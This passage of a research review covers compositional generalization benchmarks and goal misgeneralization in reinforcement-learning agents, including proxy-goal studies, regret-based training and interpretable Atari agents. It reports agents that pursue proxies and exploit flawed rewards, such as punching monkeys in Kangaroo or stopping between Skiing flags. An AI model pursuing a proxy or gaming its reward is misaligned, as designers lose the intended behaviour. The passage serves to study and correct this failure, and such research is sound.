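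These results may not test Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim, although they appear to. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), which Baroni co-wrote, showed that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. Vegner and colleagues add that simple modelling tricks are enough for a good score, and that the random split probably requires only weak systematicity.

#### COGS

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the test closer to English. The learner translates sentences into logical formulas. One training sentence is "A hedgehog ate the cake", but "hedgehog" never appears in training as the object of a verb. The test then includes "The baby liked the hedgehog", and the formula has to state that the baby did the liking and that the hedgehog was what the baby liked. *COGS* covers 21 types of gap between training and test sentences, with 1,000 test sentences for each.

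Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96–99% on ordinary new sentences but 16–35% on sentences with combinations left out of training. Scores varied by 6 to 8 points between networks that differed only in their random starting point and the order of examples. The networks handled familiar words in new roles better than new sentence structures, such as a subject modified by "on the table" when training had attached such phrases only to objects.

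But some of this difficulty came from the way COGS writes its formulas rather than from recombination itself. *ReCOGS* (2023) identified three incidental details of the format that greatly affected scores. One was that variables were numbered by the position of words in the sentence. After a revision that left the meanings unchanged, the same kinds of model did much better on new structures.

#### CFQ

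In the third benchmark, the learner has to turn questions to a database into formal queries. One example, from *-CFQ* (2020), is "Which art director of [Stepping Sisters 1932] was a parent of [Imre Sándorházi]?" The designers recorded which grammatical rules produced each question, so they could choose training and test sets that use individual rules at similar rates but differ as much as possible in their combinations of rules.

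*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) found that this difference in combinations accounted for 81–88% of the variation in the accuracy of three standard architectures, while differences in length accounted for only 11–22%. A count of unfamiliar combinations predicts the scores well even though the training and test questions look alike to a human reader.

#### gSCAN

*Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* (2020) describes gSCAN as an extension of SCAN in which an agent must connect a command to the objects in a grid world before producing the actions. In a simple example, an agent that had walked to red circles and blue squares in training would be told to walk to a red square.

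Progress on gSCAN was quick. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) found that a general-purpose transformer did well on most of the tests and beat more specialised designs. Many of its remaining errors seemed to have more to do with the language of the commands than with vision. The model also needed a surprising amount of data for such a narrow set of commands.

### Where the benchmarks stand now

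By 2025 several methods had reached nearly perfect scores on SCAN and COGS. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) objects that these methods either generate extra training data or change the architecture drastically, and that nobody has shown that the architectural changes work beyond such benchmarks. On the hardest splits of CFQ, first translating the question into an intermediate form doubled accuracy.

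One of the best SCAN scores shows how explicit structure can help. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that its system, MIRAGE, scored 99.59% after training on random grammars without any SCAN examples, but MIRAGE received a specification of SCAN's grammar at test time. Transformers that the same researchers trained directly on SCAN still failed on longer sequences and new sentence templates. So small transformers trained from scratch have much the same weakness as the recurrent networks of 2017, and MIRAGE overcame it by using the grammar it was given.

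The benchmarks are still in use. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compares two training methods on SCAN, COGS, CFQ and a set of geography questions. Benchmark results are harder to interpret for large language models, because nobody outside the developers knows which combinations were in the model's training data. Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models trained specifically for the test.

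### Training a network to recombine

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge without any built-in symbols. They trained a standard transformer on recombination by giving it a stream of small made-up languages to learn.

They first tested 25 people, who saw 14 example instructions in an invented language, with their meanings shown as rows of coloured circles, and then had to work out the meanings of 10 new ones. In one version, "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" means red, red, red. "Blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first, and "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" therefore means blue, green, red, green. The participants gave exactly the right answer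 in 80.7% of cases, and in 72.5% of cases where the answer was longer than any they had seen.

The small transformer, with about 1.4 million parameters, trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. It received the example instructions and a new instruction as one input and had to produce the circles. Its weights were fixed during the test, so it had to work out a new language from the examples alone. The most systematic network got all 10 of the human test items right when it gave its best answer. When the researchers sampled from its possible answers instead, it scored 82.4%, and 77.8% on the longer ones.

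The network also made mistakes similar to people's, such as treating every word as the name of one circle. This similarity is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had deliberately put such errors into the training answers at about the human rate. A symbolic model with the same error tendencies predicted the participants' answers about as well as the network did. The network had an advantage in a second task, where 29 other people guessed the meanings of unknown instructions without any examples.

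The method also worked on parts of the older benchmarks. On SCAN's "jump" test, a transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of the items wrong, and a meta-trained one got 0.22% wrong. On the COGS items with words in new roles, the error fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But the meta-trained networks got every item wrong on the SCAN test that required longer outputs and the COGS tests that required new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni say that a standard network trained this way will not generalize to episodes unlike those in its training. That fits the scaling result, in which broad coverage produced recombination within the range covered.

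Later work has extended the approach. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) adapts it to abstract spatial puzzles. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a meta-trained network handled combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples.

### The objections to the meta-learning study

Woydt and colleagues question how new the test languages were. If one ignores which word names which colour or rule, 179 of the 200 validation languages had a combination of rules that had already occurred in training. The network could therefore succeed by recalling the combination and working out what each word stands for. This objection doesn't apply to the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni had made sure that the language in the human test combined familiar rules in a way that no training language did, even after any exchange of words and colours.

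Woydt and colleagues then reran one of the trained networks on the stored test languages. On the three worst, it got 41%, 52% and 54% right. On the worst, it treated a word that meant "twice" as if it meant "thrice". The only example with "twice" also contained "thrice", so the evidence was weak, but a careful reader would at least have suspected that the two words did different things. These are the worst cases of many, so they are a poor guide to the average, but they show that the network cannot check a guessed rule against the examples it was given. Woydt and colleagues think systematic learners need to revise their guesses in this way, and they regard language models trained by RL to reason step by step as an important advance towards doing so.

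Goodale and Mascarenhas make a stronger case. They kept the language and the 14 examples from the human test, and generated 100 new instructions the same way Lake and Baroni had generated theirs. The network got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours, 24 right under only some assignments, and 25 wrong under all of them. On one instruction, its accuracy was 62% when the colour that had appeared only on its own in the examples was green, and 16% when it was yellow. Colours are interchangeable in this task, so a system that followed the rules would be equally accurate in both cases.

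They also varied the rule that repeats a colour three times. The training rules had always produced between two and eight circles, and the network could not learn a rule that repeated a colour nine times, or only once. When they trained new networks without rules of length four, those networks could not reliably handle that length, even though their training had included both shorter and longer rules.

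Lake suggested in correspondence that the order of the examples might be responsible. Shuffling them did help, raising the share of correct answers on one instruction from 46% to 64%, though Goodale and Mascarenhas count this sensitivity to order as a further sign of fragility. Their results at unfamiliar lengths mostly confirm a limit that Lake and Baroni had already stated. The uneven results within the original language are more damaging, because there the network had everything it needed. Nobody has yet tested people on the new instructions. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, which seems likely, but the original participants were also wrong about a fifth of the time.

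They also object on philosophical grounds that even perfect scores would not explain why a network with one ability also has related ones, and that Lake and Baroni do not explain what in their training guarantees this. This is a fair reading of Fodor and Pylyshyn. The objection matters less to someone who wants a reliable system, although a guarantee would be worth more than any number of passed tests.

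### Two larger comparisons

Neither side of that dispute compared many architectures under the same conditions. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) did so for images in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, training more than 5,000 models across six datasets. The models had to name attributes of an object, such as its size, shape and colour.

The difficulty of a test depends on how similar the training images are to the test images. If the test shows a small blue cube and training included small blue balls and large blue cubes, the nearest training images share two of its three attributes. In the hardest tests of recombination, some test objects share only one attribute with even the closest training image. On two of the datasets, most models scored close to 100% on the easier tests but performed poorly on the hardest. No model performed well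 when an attribute value was missing from training altogether. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same architecture only because they left different amounts out of training.

Models with built-in structure, in the form of a separate sub-network for each attribute, beat the best ordinary architecture by about 21 points on average, but they added three to six times the ordinary network's total number of parameters. Camposampiero and colleagues then separated only the first layer and let the attributes share the rest. This added at most 16% more parameters and raised accuracy over the ordinary version by about 23 points on average. On CLEVR, a dataset of simple rendered objects, accuracy rose from 25% to 54%.

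This is some of the clearest evidence that structure improves recombination, since the comparison used the same images and the same basic network. But somebody has to list the attributes in advance and label them in the training images, and 54% is still far below what a rule would achieve.

The second comparison concerns language. In *The Learnability of Model-Theoretic Interpretation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*, Brasoveanu and Dotlačil (2026) trained 140 models of seven architectures to map sentences to the situations in which they would be true. Slides for an earlier version with 80 models (Brasoveanu and Dotlačil, 2025) describe a small world of three people, three games, three toys and four locations. In the hardest test, the network has to interpret a sentence that pairs a person with a toy when no training sentence, however worded, contained that pairing.

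Their scoring guards against half-learned answers. After "Charlie beats Heidi", a network might have learned only that someone won and someone lost. So it gets credit for raising the probability that Charlie won, and loses credit if it also raises the probability that Heidi won. The credit is the share of the remaining doubt that the sentence removes,

(P(a|z) − P(a)) / (1 − P(a)),

where P(a) is the probability of the event beforehand and P(a|z) the probability after the network has processed the sentence. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5. When the probability falls, the score is negative.

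On the easy tests, architectures of similar size did about equally well. On the hardest test, two types of recurrent network with "gates", which control what the network keeps in memory, beat the transformers, but a recurrent network without gates did not. None of these networks has built-in symbols, so a design choice unrelated to symbols can also change how well a network recombines what it has learned. Adding explicit information about the people and things involved to the training targets improved scores on the hardest test for most architectures, especially the gated ones. The models in the earlier version had only about 66,000 parameters, so the ranking may well not hold for large transformers.

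### What large end-to-end models did in 2026

These failures don't show a limit on neural networks in general, mainly because the tested networks were small. Much larger models produced proofs of open mathematical problems in 2026.

A new proof puts known definitions and lemmas together in an order no one has used before. It's hard to see how a system could produce many new proofs without being able to recombine what it has learned. It is no longer reasonable to conclude from the SCAN results that networks need hand-built symbols before they can reason in new ways. The networks that failed on SCAN were small and had to answer in one go, whereas current models train on far more data and can write out intermediate steps and correct them.

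Systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense concerns how evenly an ability extends across variants of a task. Solved problems show a high level of skill, but not that the same system would handle every rearrangement of an easy task. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, and failed attempts do no harm if a proof checker catches them, but an agent acting in the world may not get a second attempt. Solved problems also don't supply the explanation of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded.

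### Tests in which the goal is given

All of these benchmarks specify the task. Each SCAN command, COGS sentence and CFQ question has one correct output. In Lake and Baroni's invented languages, the learner has to infer the rules, but its aim is still to translate the instruction. None of the benchmarks involves a reward that two different goals would satisfy equally well in training. A network that cannot carry out "jump twice" because the combination is new shows capability misgeneralization. We could not tell from a perfect score which goal an agent would pursue when its training is consistent with several.

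A small change would turn gSCAN into a test of goals. During training, the agent would follow commands to walk to the red square, which would always be in the top right corner. For the test, the experimenter would move the square. An agent that went efficiently to the empty corner would have kept its skill but learned a proxy goal, as in CoinRun. An agent that wandered would simply have failed. Both agents would score zero if the benchmark counts only exactly correct action sequences.

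An example in the objections to the meta-learning study shows that such a score can hide different kinds of error. On the instruction with 46% correct answers, another 24% of the network's answers matched a different grouping of the words, and the remaining 30% matched no possible grouping. Only the first kind of error follows a coherent rule, though not the intended one. To tell the two kinds apart, an experimenter has to name the rival rule in advance and check the answers against it, as Brasoveanu and Dotlacil do with their competing events and as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin.

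## How training history and data shape goals in ordinary networks

The natural baseline for a structured system is an ordinary end-to-end network, whose designers control only its training. The network's goal can be fairly predictable if we know which tasks it learned and in what order. Designers can also change the goal by changing the training levels, and this is the main alternative to adding structure.

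### Agents trained on coloured shapes

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes agents trained in randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes. Each agent saw only pixels, and its maze contained a goal object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps.

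Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) gave twelve goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained a separate copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals for another 3 million steps, which made 96 two-stage agents. Later they added agents whose mazes also contained a worthless second object, a "distractor", bringing the total to 298. The paper also reports 190 training pipelines, which seems to include only the later additions, since 12 + 96 + 190 = 298.

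For the test, they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. An extra colour and two extra shapes brought the number of objects to 24, which made 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes per pair. For most pairs, training had given the agents little or no reason to prefer one object to the other, so they could easily have behaved erratically.

To check whether they did, Brown and Young borrowed the Elo system that ranks chess players. For each agent, every object gets a score V, and the chance that the agent picks A over B is

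1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A 400-point lead in score means odds of ten to one. The scores were fitted on three quarters of the pairs and used to predict the rest. They correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near ties. The predictions could not have been this accurate if the agents had mostly had circular preferences, such as cross over ring, ring over plus and plus over cross.

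Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature gives a score for the feature itself. Shape generally mattered more than colour. The cross shape had the strongest influence and black, also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, but the one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent also chose by colour when colour and shape pointed to different objects. Which feature dominates seems to depend on the particular features and how easily the network picks them up.

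Agents also continued to value features of earlier goals after training on new ones. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still valued blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and largely kept it from learning to value the new one. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses far less than an agent trained on red crosses alone.

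### A model of how the values form

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call "latent policy gradients". It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. A list φ of ones and zeros records which of ten colours and shapes an object has. A table S, the same for all agents, describes how readily each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. The value of an object is then

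v = φ · Sw,

and the chance that the agent goes to the object when it is the only one in the maze is p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

The simulation adjusts w to raise p for the current goal, with a bonus for randomness whose weight is τ. Without a distractor, each adjustment is

(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ.

The adjustments stop when v reaches 1/τ. A whole training stage therefore has the approximate effect

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / |Sᵀφ|²] · Sᵀφ.

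The term 1/τ − v_old is how far the goal's value still has to rise. If the goal has a feature that the agent already values, this gap is small, so the goal's other feature gains little value. Likewise, in the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, an animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

We can work through an example using the published values for τ and S. Every feature in the table starts at zero for simplicity, and we assume that each stage runs until the adjustments stop.

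| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

In the last row, red has gained value, the cross has gained much less than it would have alone, and the diamond has kept nearly all of its value. The feature values add up to 1.43 for a red cross and 1.67 for a red diamond, so the model predicts that an agent in a maze with both would go to the red diamond, its old goal, more often than to the red cross, the goal in its latest training. The order is the same with the fitted starting values, which are below zero. This is a calculation from the model, not a measurement from the paper, but it shows why good performance in the last stage of training is weak evidence that an earlier goal has gone.

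The model fits the agents' choices well. Brown and Young measure its error by how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones. The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing and 0.204 for a version that uses only the last training stage. The model predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% when the researchers disregarded how often an agent reached neither object. A version fitted only to one-stage agents also predicted the choices of two-stage agents much better than guessing did. The order of the stages mattered less overall than the individual examples suggest, since a version that ignored order had an error of 0.153.

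### Goals with parts that still generalize badly

A sum of feature values is a simple compositional goal. Fitting such a sum directly to each agent's choices, with a separate value for each feature, gave an error of 0.125. Fitting a separate value for each whole object gave an error of 0.092. Feature values alone therefore achieve about 88% of the improvement over guessing that is possible with a value for every object.

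These networks had no built-in symbols, yet their goals consisted largely of reusable parts. Those goals were not necessarily the intended ones. A designer who wants an agent to pursue only red crosses needs a goal that requires both features. An additive goal gives a blue cross part of the value of a red one, and training on red crosses alone never reveals the difference between these goals because the color and shape always occur together. The systematic recombination of values leads the agent to pursue objects it was never rewarded for reaching. Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models handle new combinations in the same additive way.

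The parts do make a wrong goal easier to anticipate, because someone who knows the training history can predict which new objects will attract the agent before deploying it. But the experimenters chose the features and built every object out of them, so an additive model was likely to fit. A similar model of CoinRun would work only if someone thought to include "far right" as a feature. Brown and Young also used one type of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent. The advantage of shape over colour partly reflects a known bias of that type of network.

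Language models may carry over values from earlier training in a similar way. Arghal and colleagues found that their agent was drawn to a useless key. They conjectured that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, but they did not test this.

Brown and Young's formula also suggests a remedy that doesn't require changing the network. Adding one well-chosen object can help the agent learn which feature matters. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red diamond. Training then raises the value of the cross shape and lowers the value of the diamond shape. Both objects are red, so red gains value only to the extent that the agent still fails to reach either one.

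### Why average reward tolerates a proxy

It is hard to ensure that training includes enough situations that distinguish between possible goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this problem with a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In most training levels the cheese is in the top-left corner, so going to the corner works as well as going to the cheese. Only the few levels with the cheese elsewhere distinguish the two goals.

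Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average reward. Suppose the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training levels are separating levels. A mouse that always heads for the corner does as well as possible in the other 99% and loses at most 1 point in each separating level, so its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible. In practice, training stops at a policy that is only nearly optimal, which could be the corner-seeking mouse if the allowed gap is 0.01 or more.

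If 90% of the levels in deployment are separating levels and pursuing the corner loses more than 0.8 points in each, the average loss exceeds 0.72 points. In general, let α be the share of separating levels in training, β their share in deployment, C the loss that pursuing the proxy can exceed in each such level, and ε the shortfall allowed in training. If α ≤ ε, some policy that passes training pursues the proxy and loses more than βC on average in deployment.

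The theorem shows only that training may produce such a policy. Whether it does depends on which policies the network learns most easily. Friedl and colleagues proved a similar possibility result for training that cannot distinguish two goals at all. Here the training data does include examples that distinguish the goals, but they are too rare to noticeably affect the average.

### Why worst-case regret does not

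Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead minimize the worst-case regret, which is the best reward obtainable in a level minus the reward the agent gets. During training, an adversary selects the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce it. If the mouse ignores cheese outside the corner, the adversary can keep choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere.

The second theorem shows that this works if the training comes close enough to its ideal:

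1. The agent can see the whole level, so there is a policy that acts optimally in every level and has no regret anywhere.
2. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero.
3. A policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels the adversary could choose.
4. The deployment levels are one such mixture, so the policy loses at most ε there.

The proportion of separating levels in the original training data does not appear in this bound. A further result shows that any policy within ε of the best on every mixture of levels also meets the regret criterion. The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot see the whole level, because even the best policy may then have some regret.

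Minimizing regret is different from maximizing the worst-case reward. An adversary that looks for low rewards can choose mazes where walls block off the cheese, from which the agent learns nothing. In experiments with this kind of adversary, such mazes made up around 80% of its collection for most training mixtures, and the agents did badly even on ordinary levels. Unsolvable mazes cause no regret, because no policy could do better on them.

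The guarantee holds only if the designers can generate the separating levels and the reward is correct in those levels. The designers don't need to know what the proxy is. If the reward is wrong in those levels, the adversary will find the mistakes and train the agent on them.

### The grid-world results

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two regret-based methods. Robust prioritized level replay keeps a collection of levels where regret seems high and retrains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small random changes to those levels. The researchers estimated regret using either the exact best possible reward or the highest reward the agent had earned in that level.

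The test used three kinds of maze:

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy | Share of separating levels needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Also collect keys for their own sake | About 10% |

Below these shares, ordinarily trained agents did well on levels like those in training but pursued the proxy on separating levels. In the corner environment, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of training levels were separating levels, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

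On the dish task, at the lowest shares of separating levels, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still gave less protection than 200 million steps of most of the regret-based methods. When 0.1% of the levels were separating levels, though, ordinary training gradually overcame the proxy, as expected if longer training reduces the tolerated shortfall.

The form of the input also mattered in the dish task. The main version encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, to make the dish easier to learn. With a single copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low shares. This fits Brown and Young's finding that some features gain value more readily than others. A designer who gives an agent a list of objects also influences what will be easy to learn, whether deliberately or not.

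The regret-based methods did not always work. When training contained no separating levels, the main versions had none to select, and their agents pursued the proxy. ACCEL could overcome this only if its random changes could move the cheese or alter the numbers of keys and chests. Maps of the agents' performance also showed that some otherwise successful agents failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

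The worst result came from ACCEL on keys and chests with estimated regret, which did worse than ordinary training. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, whereas separating levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, the agent seldom earned a high reward by chance, so the estimate of the highest achievable reward stayed too low and the adversary overlooked the separating levels. More generally, if an agent pursues a proxy so consistently that it never succeeds in a level, the estimated regret there is zero.

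Researchers are working on better estimates of regret, because calculating it exactly requires the optimal policy, which is out of reach in complex environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) cites evidence that two common substitutes correlate poorly with how much an agent can learn from a level. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) propose an estimate that compares the best outcome an agent predicted for itself during an attempt with what it went on to achieve. Combined with a program that builds each maze as the agent explores it, this estimate consistently outperformed earlier methods, especially in larger mazes.

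Mead and colleagues designed their estimate to find difficult levels, not levels that separate two goals. Because an agent's predictions can make an impossible level look promising, they score any level the agent has never solved as zero. This rule is sensible for teaching skills, but it could discard a solvable level in which the agent always pursues a proxy and so never solves it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run, since more capable AI should also make a better adversary.

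### Feedback from a language model

In two 2024 experiments, researchers tried to correct goals when designers could not simply use the true reward to train on levels that separate the intended goal from its proxy. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to supervise a maze agent. For the first 50 million training steps, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. The researchers then gave the language model 300 of the agent's attempts and asked how the training might fail to generalize. In 80% of the queries, the response included the problem that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.

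They next ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and had GPT-4 compare pairs of attempts. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it in place of the original reward for the last 25 million training steps, in the original mazes. The method improved generalization for seven sizes of the cheese region and made no difference for three. It did not help when the region was a single spot, because the agent then behaved the same way in training under either goal.

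In 77% of cases, GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese, but it solved only 10% of mazes itself, which shows that a supervisor need not be able to do the task. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. A better judge would not fix the failure with a single spot, because it still could not distinguish two identical paths. The later regret-based work avoids this problem by training the agent in levels where the paths differ.

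### Asking a mentor

The other approach lets an agent ask for help after deployment. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, using a mentor agent trained on randomly placed coins. The first agent asked for help whenever its choice of action was unusually uncertain. This earned more reward than never asking, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. Asking when the agent's internal activations were anomalous only matched random asking.

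To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two further policies on the test levels to decide when to call the mentor. The policy given the screen as input called the mentor 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The policy given only the original agent's internal activations called the mentor 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not, mostly near ledges. The researchers conclude that the original agent probably did not represent the coin. The coin's position had never mattered in training, so tracking it would not have improved the agent's performance. If so, CoinRun is harder to classify as a goal failure under Shah and colleagues' definition.

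Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that an agent with a mentor must, in general, either ask for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense, however, the rate of asking can fall towards zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the positive result to environments where some mistakes are permanent, if the agent can transfer what it learns between similar states. The CoinRun result suggests that this condition may be hard to meet in practice, because a network that ignores coins does not distinguish a level with the coin in the wrong place from any other level.

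Experiments have not found a reliable rule for when an agent should ask an expert for help. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, using more than 2,600 trained policies. No method was consistently best, and all of them fell well short of the best achievable performance.

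## Game agents that see objects and relations instead of pixels

The CoinRun agent in the mentor experiment probably did not represent the coin at all. One remedy is to give an agent a list of objects instead of pixels. A research group at the Technical University of Darmstadt has tested this extensively on Atari 2600 games. Its object-based agents handle some changes better than pixel agents, but they can learn the same shortcuts. The more dependable benefit is that people can see and remove the shortcuts.

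### How a SCoBot chooses an action

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced Successive Concept Bottleneck agents, or SCoBots. A concept bottleneck is a layer that forces every decision to pass through named, human-readable concepts. A SCoBot works in three stages:

1. **Objects.** An extractor turns the latest frames into a list. In Pong, the list contains the two paddles and the ball, each with properties such as its current position, previous position, size and colour.
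2. **Relations.** Fixed functions turn the list into quantities such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one object. People choose these functions, and training does not change them.
3. **Action.** A small neural network learns by RL to choose actions from these quantities. An algorithm called VIPER then builds a decision tree that imitates the network, and the tree plays the game.

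The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about named quantities. In one Skiing position, for example, the agent steers right because its horizontal distance from the left flag is more than 15 pixels. (Other methods train the tree directly and need no network to copy.)

People can intervene at each stage. They can delete an object, property or relation before training, or use the relations to write an extra reward. Delfosse and colleagues call the deletion "pruning" and call agents that have had either kind of help "guided".

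On nine Atari games, after 20 million frames of training, SCoBots broadly matched pixel agents trained with the same algorithm and did better on five of the games. Requiring every decision to be based on readable concepts therefore did little to reduce performance in the original games.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. When Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of an unguided SCoBot, they found that it largely ignored the ball and based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles.

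Staying level with the opponent works because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay. When the researchers recorded positions every tenth frame over 100,000 frames of play by a random agent, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. An agent that stays level with the opponent is therefore nearly always level with the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

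The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agents could still see the ball, so they had the information they needed to return it. Both the pixel agents and the unguided SCoBots fell to the level of random play.

Importance maps, a common tool for inspecting pixel agents, had not revealed the problem. These maps highlight the parts of an image that influence a decision, and they marked the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would also watch. They could show that the opponent's paddle mattered to the agent, but not how the agent used it.

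So giving the agent a list of objects was not enough to make it track the ball. The list may even have made the shortcut easier to learn, because the distance between the paddles was directly available, much as the toy goal language already had a term for "right wall". The distance to the ball was just as available, but the agent had almost no reason to prefer it in the training games.

The researchers fixed this by deleting the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting SCoBot could play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. It won the normal game by an average of 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the unguided agent, so ignoring the opponent did not lower its score. Adding a reward for staying level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the opponent.

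This is good evidence that structure can make an unwanted rule easier to find and correct. But the correction came from a person who knew Pong can be played without seeing the opponent. A pixel agent might also learn to follow the ball if someone painted over the opponent during training, so the tree helped mainly by showing what needed to be removed.

Pruning can also remove something useful. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) compared pruned and unpruned agents that received exact object data. In Boxing, pruning lowered the average score of their two-layer network from 93.0 to 78.8.

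### Is the Pong failure a wrong goal or a lost skill?

The result of the invisible-opponent test looks like capability misgeneralization, though Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong failure "goal misalignment" and compare it to CoinRun. The CoinRun agent kept its skill, but the Pong agent could no longer return the ball and did not achieve anything else.

The likely mechanism supports the same conclusion. An agent that has learned to stay level with the opponent loses its reference point when the opponent disappears. According to Grandien and colleagues, the SCoBots software fills in zeros for an object it cannot find, so the tree was probably steering by a meaningless number.

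A visible but motionless opponent is a better test because the agent can still follow it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) ran a version in which the opponent freezes whenever the ball moves towards the agent. A pixel agent trained with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15. Random play loses by about 21, so the agent kept a little of its skill.

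We would expect roughly this result if the agent moved to the height of the frozen paddle and waited there, competently pursuing the wrong goal. But an agent that moved aimlessly and returned a few balls by luck might also lose by 15. We could tell these cases apart with a record of where the agent moved its paddle, but not from the score alone.

Even such a record would leave two explanations. The agent may have the goal of matching the opponent's height, or it may have the goal of returning the ball and use the opponent to estimate where the ball is, as Delfosse and colleagues (2025) describe it. Both produce the same movements in this test. The second explanation is closer to a fault in perception than to a wrong goal. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it would also matter whether a little retraining would make the agent follow the ball.

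In Pong, the agent loses skill because of a shortcut when the opponent is invisible, and it may show goal misgeneralization when the opponent is motionless. Pong provides weaker evidence about learned goals than CoinRun does.

### Kangaroo and the wrong reward

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. But an agent can collect more points by punching monkeys than by climbing, so RL agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch.

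This is an error in the reward. The agents score well in the same game they trained on, but the score they were trained to maximize fails to capture the rescue. Better perception cannot solve this, because punching earns more points even when an agent knows exactly where the joey is.

Delfosse and colleagues (2024) added a reward for progress towards the joey, given when the agent moved up or moved in the correct direction along each floor. The guided SCoBots then completed the level in every test. The named objects made this reward easy to write, since the program already had the kangaroo's position.

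A reward that is easy to write can still be wrong. In Skiing, the player has to pass between pairs of flags. The researchers first added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between them, so they had to add another reward for speed. The agent then scored about −6,500 on average, compared with −23,000 for agents without the extra rewards and −4,300 for people.

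### Easier games that the agents fail

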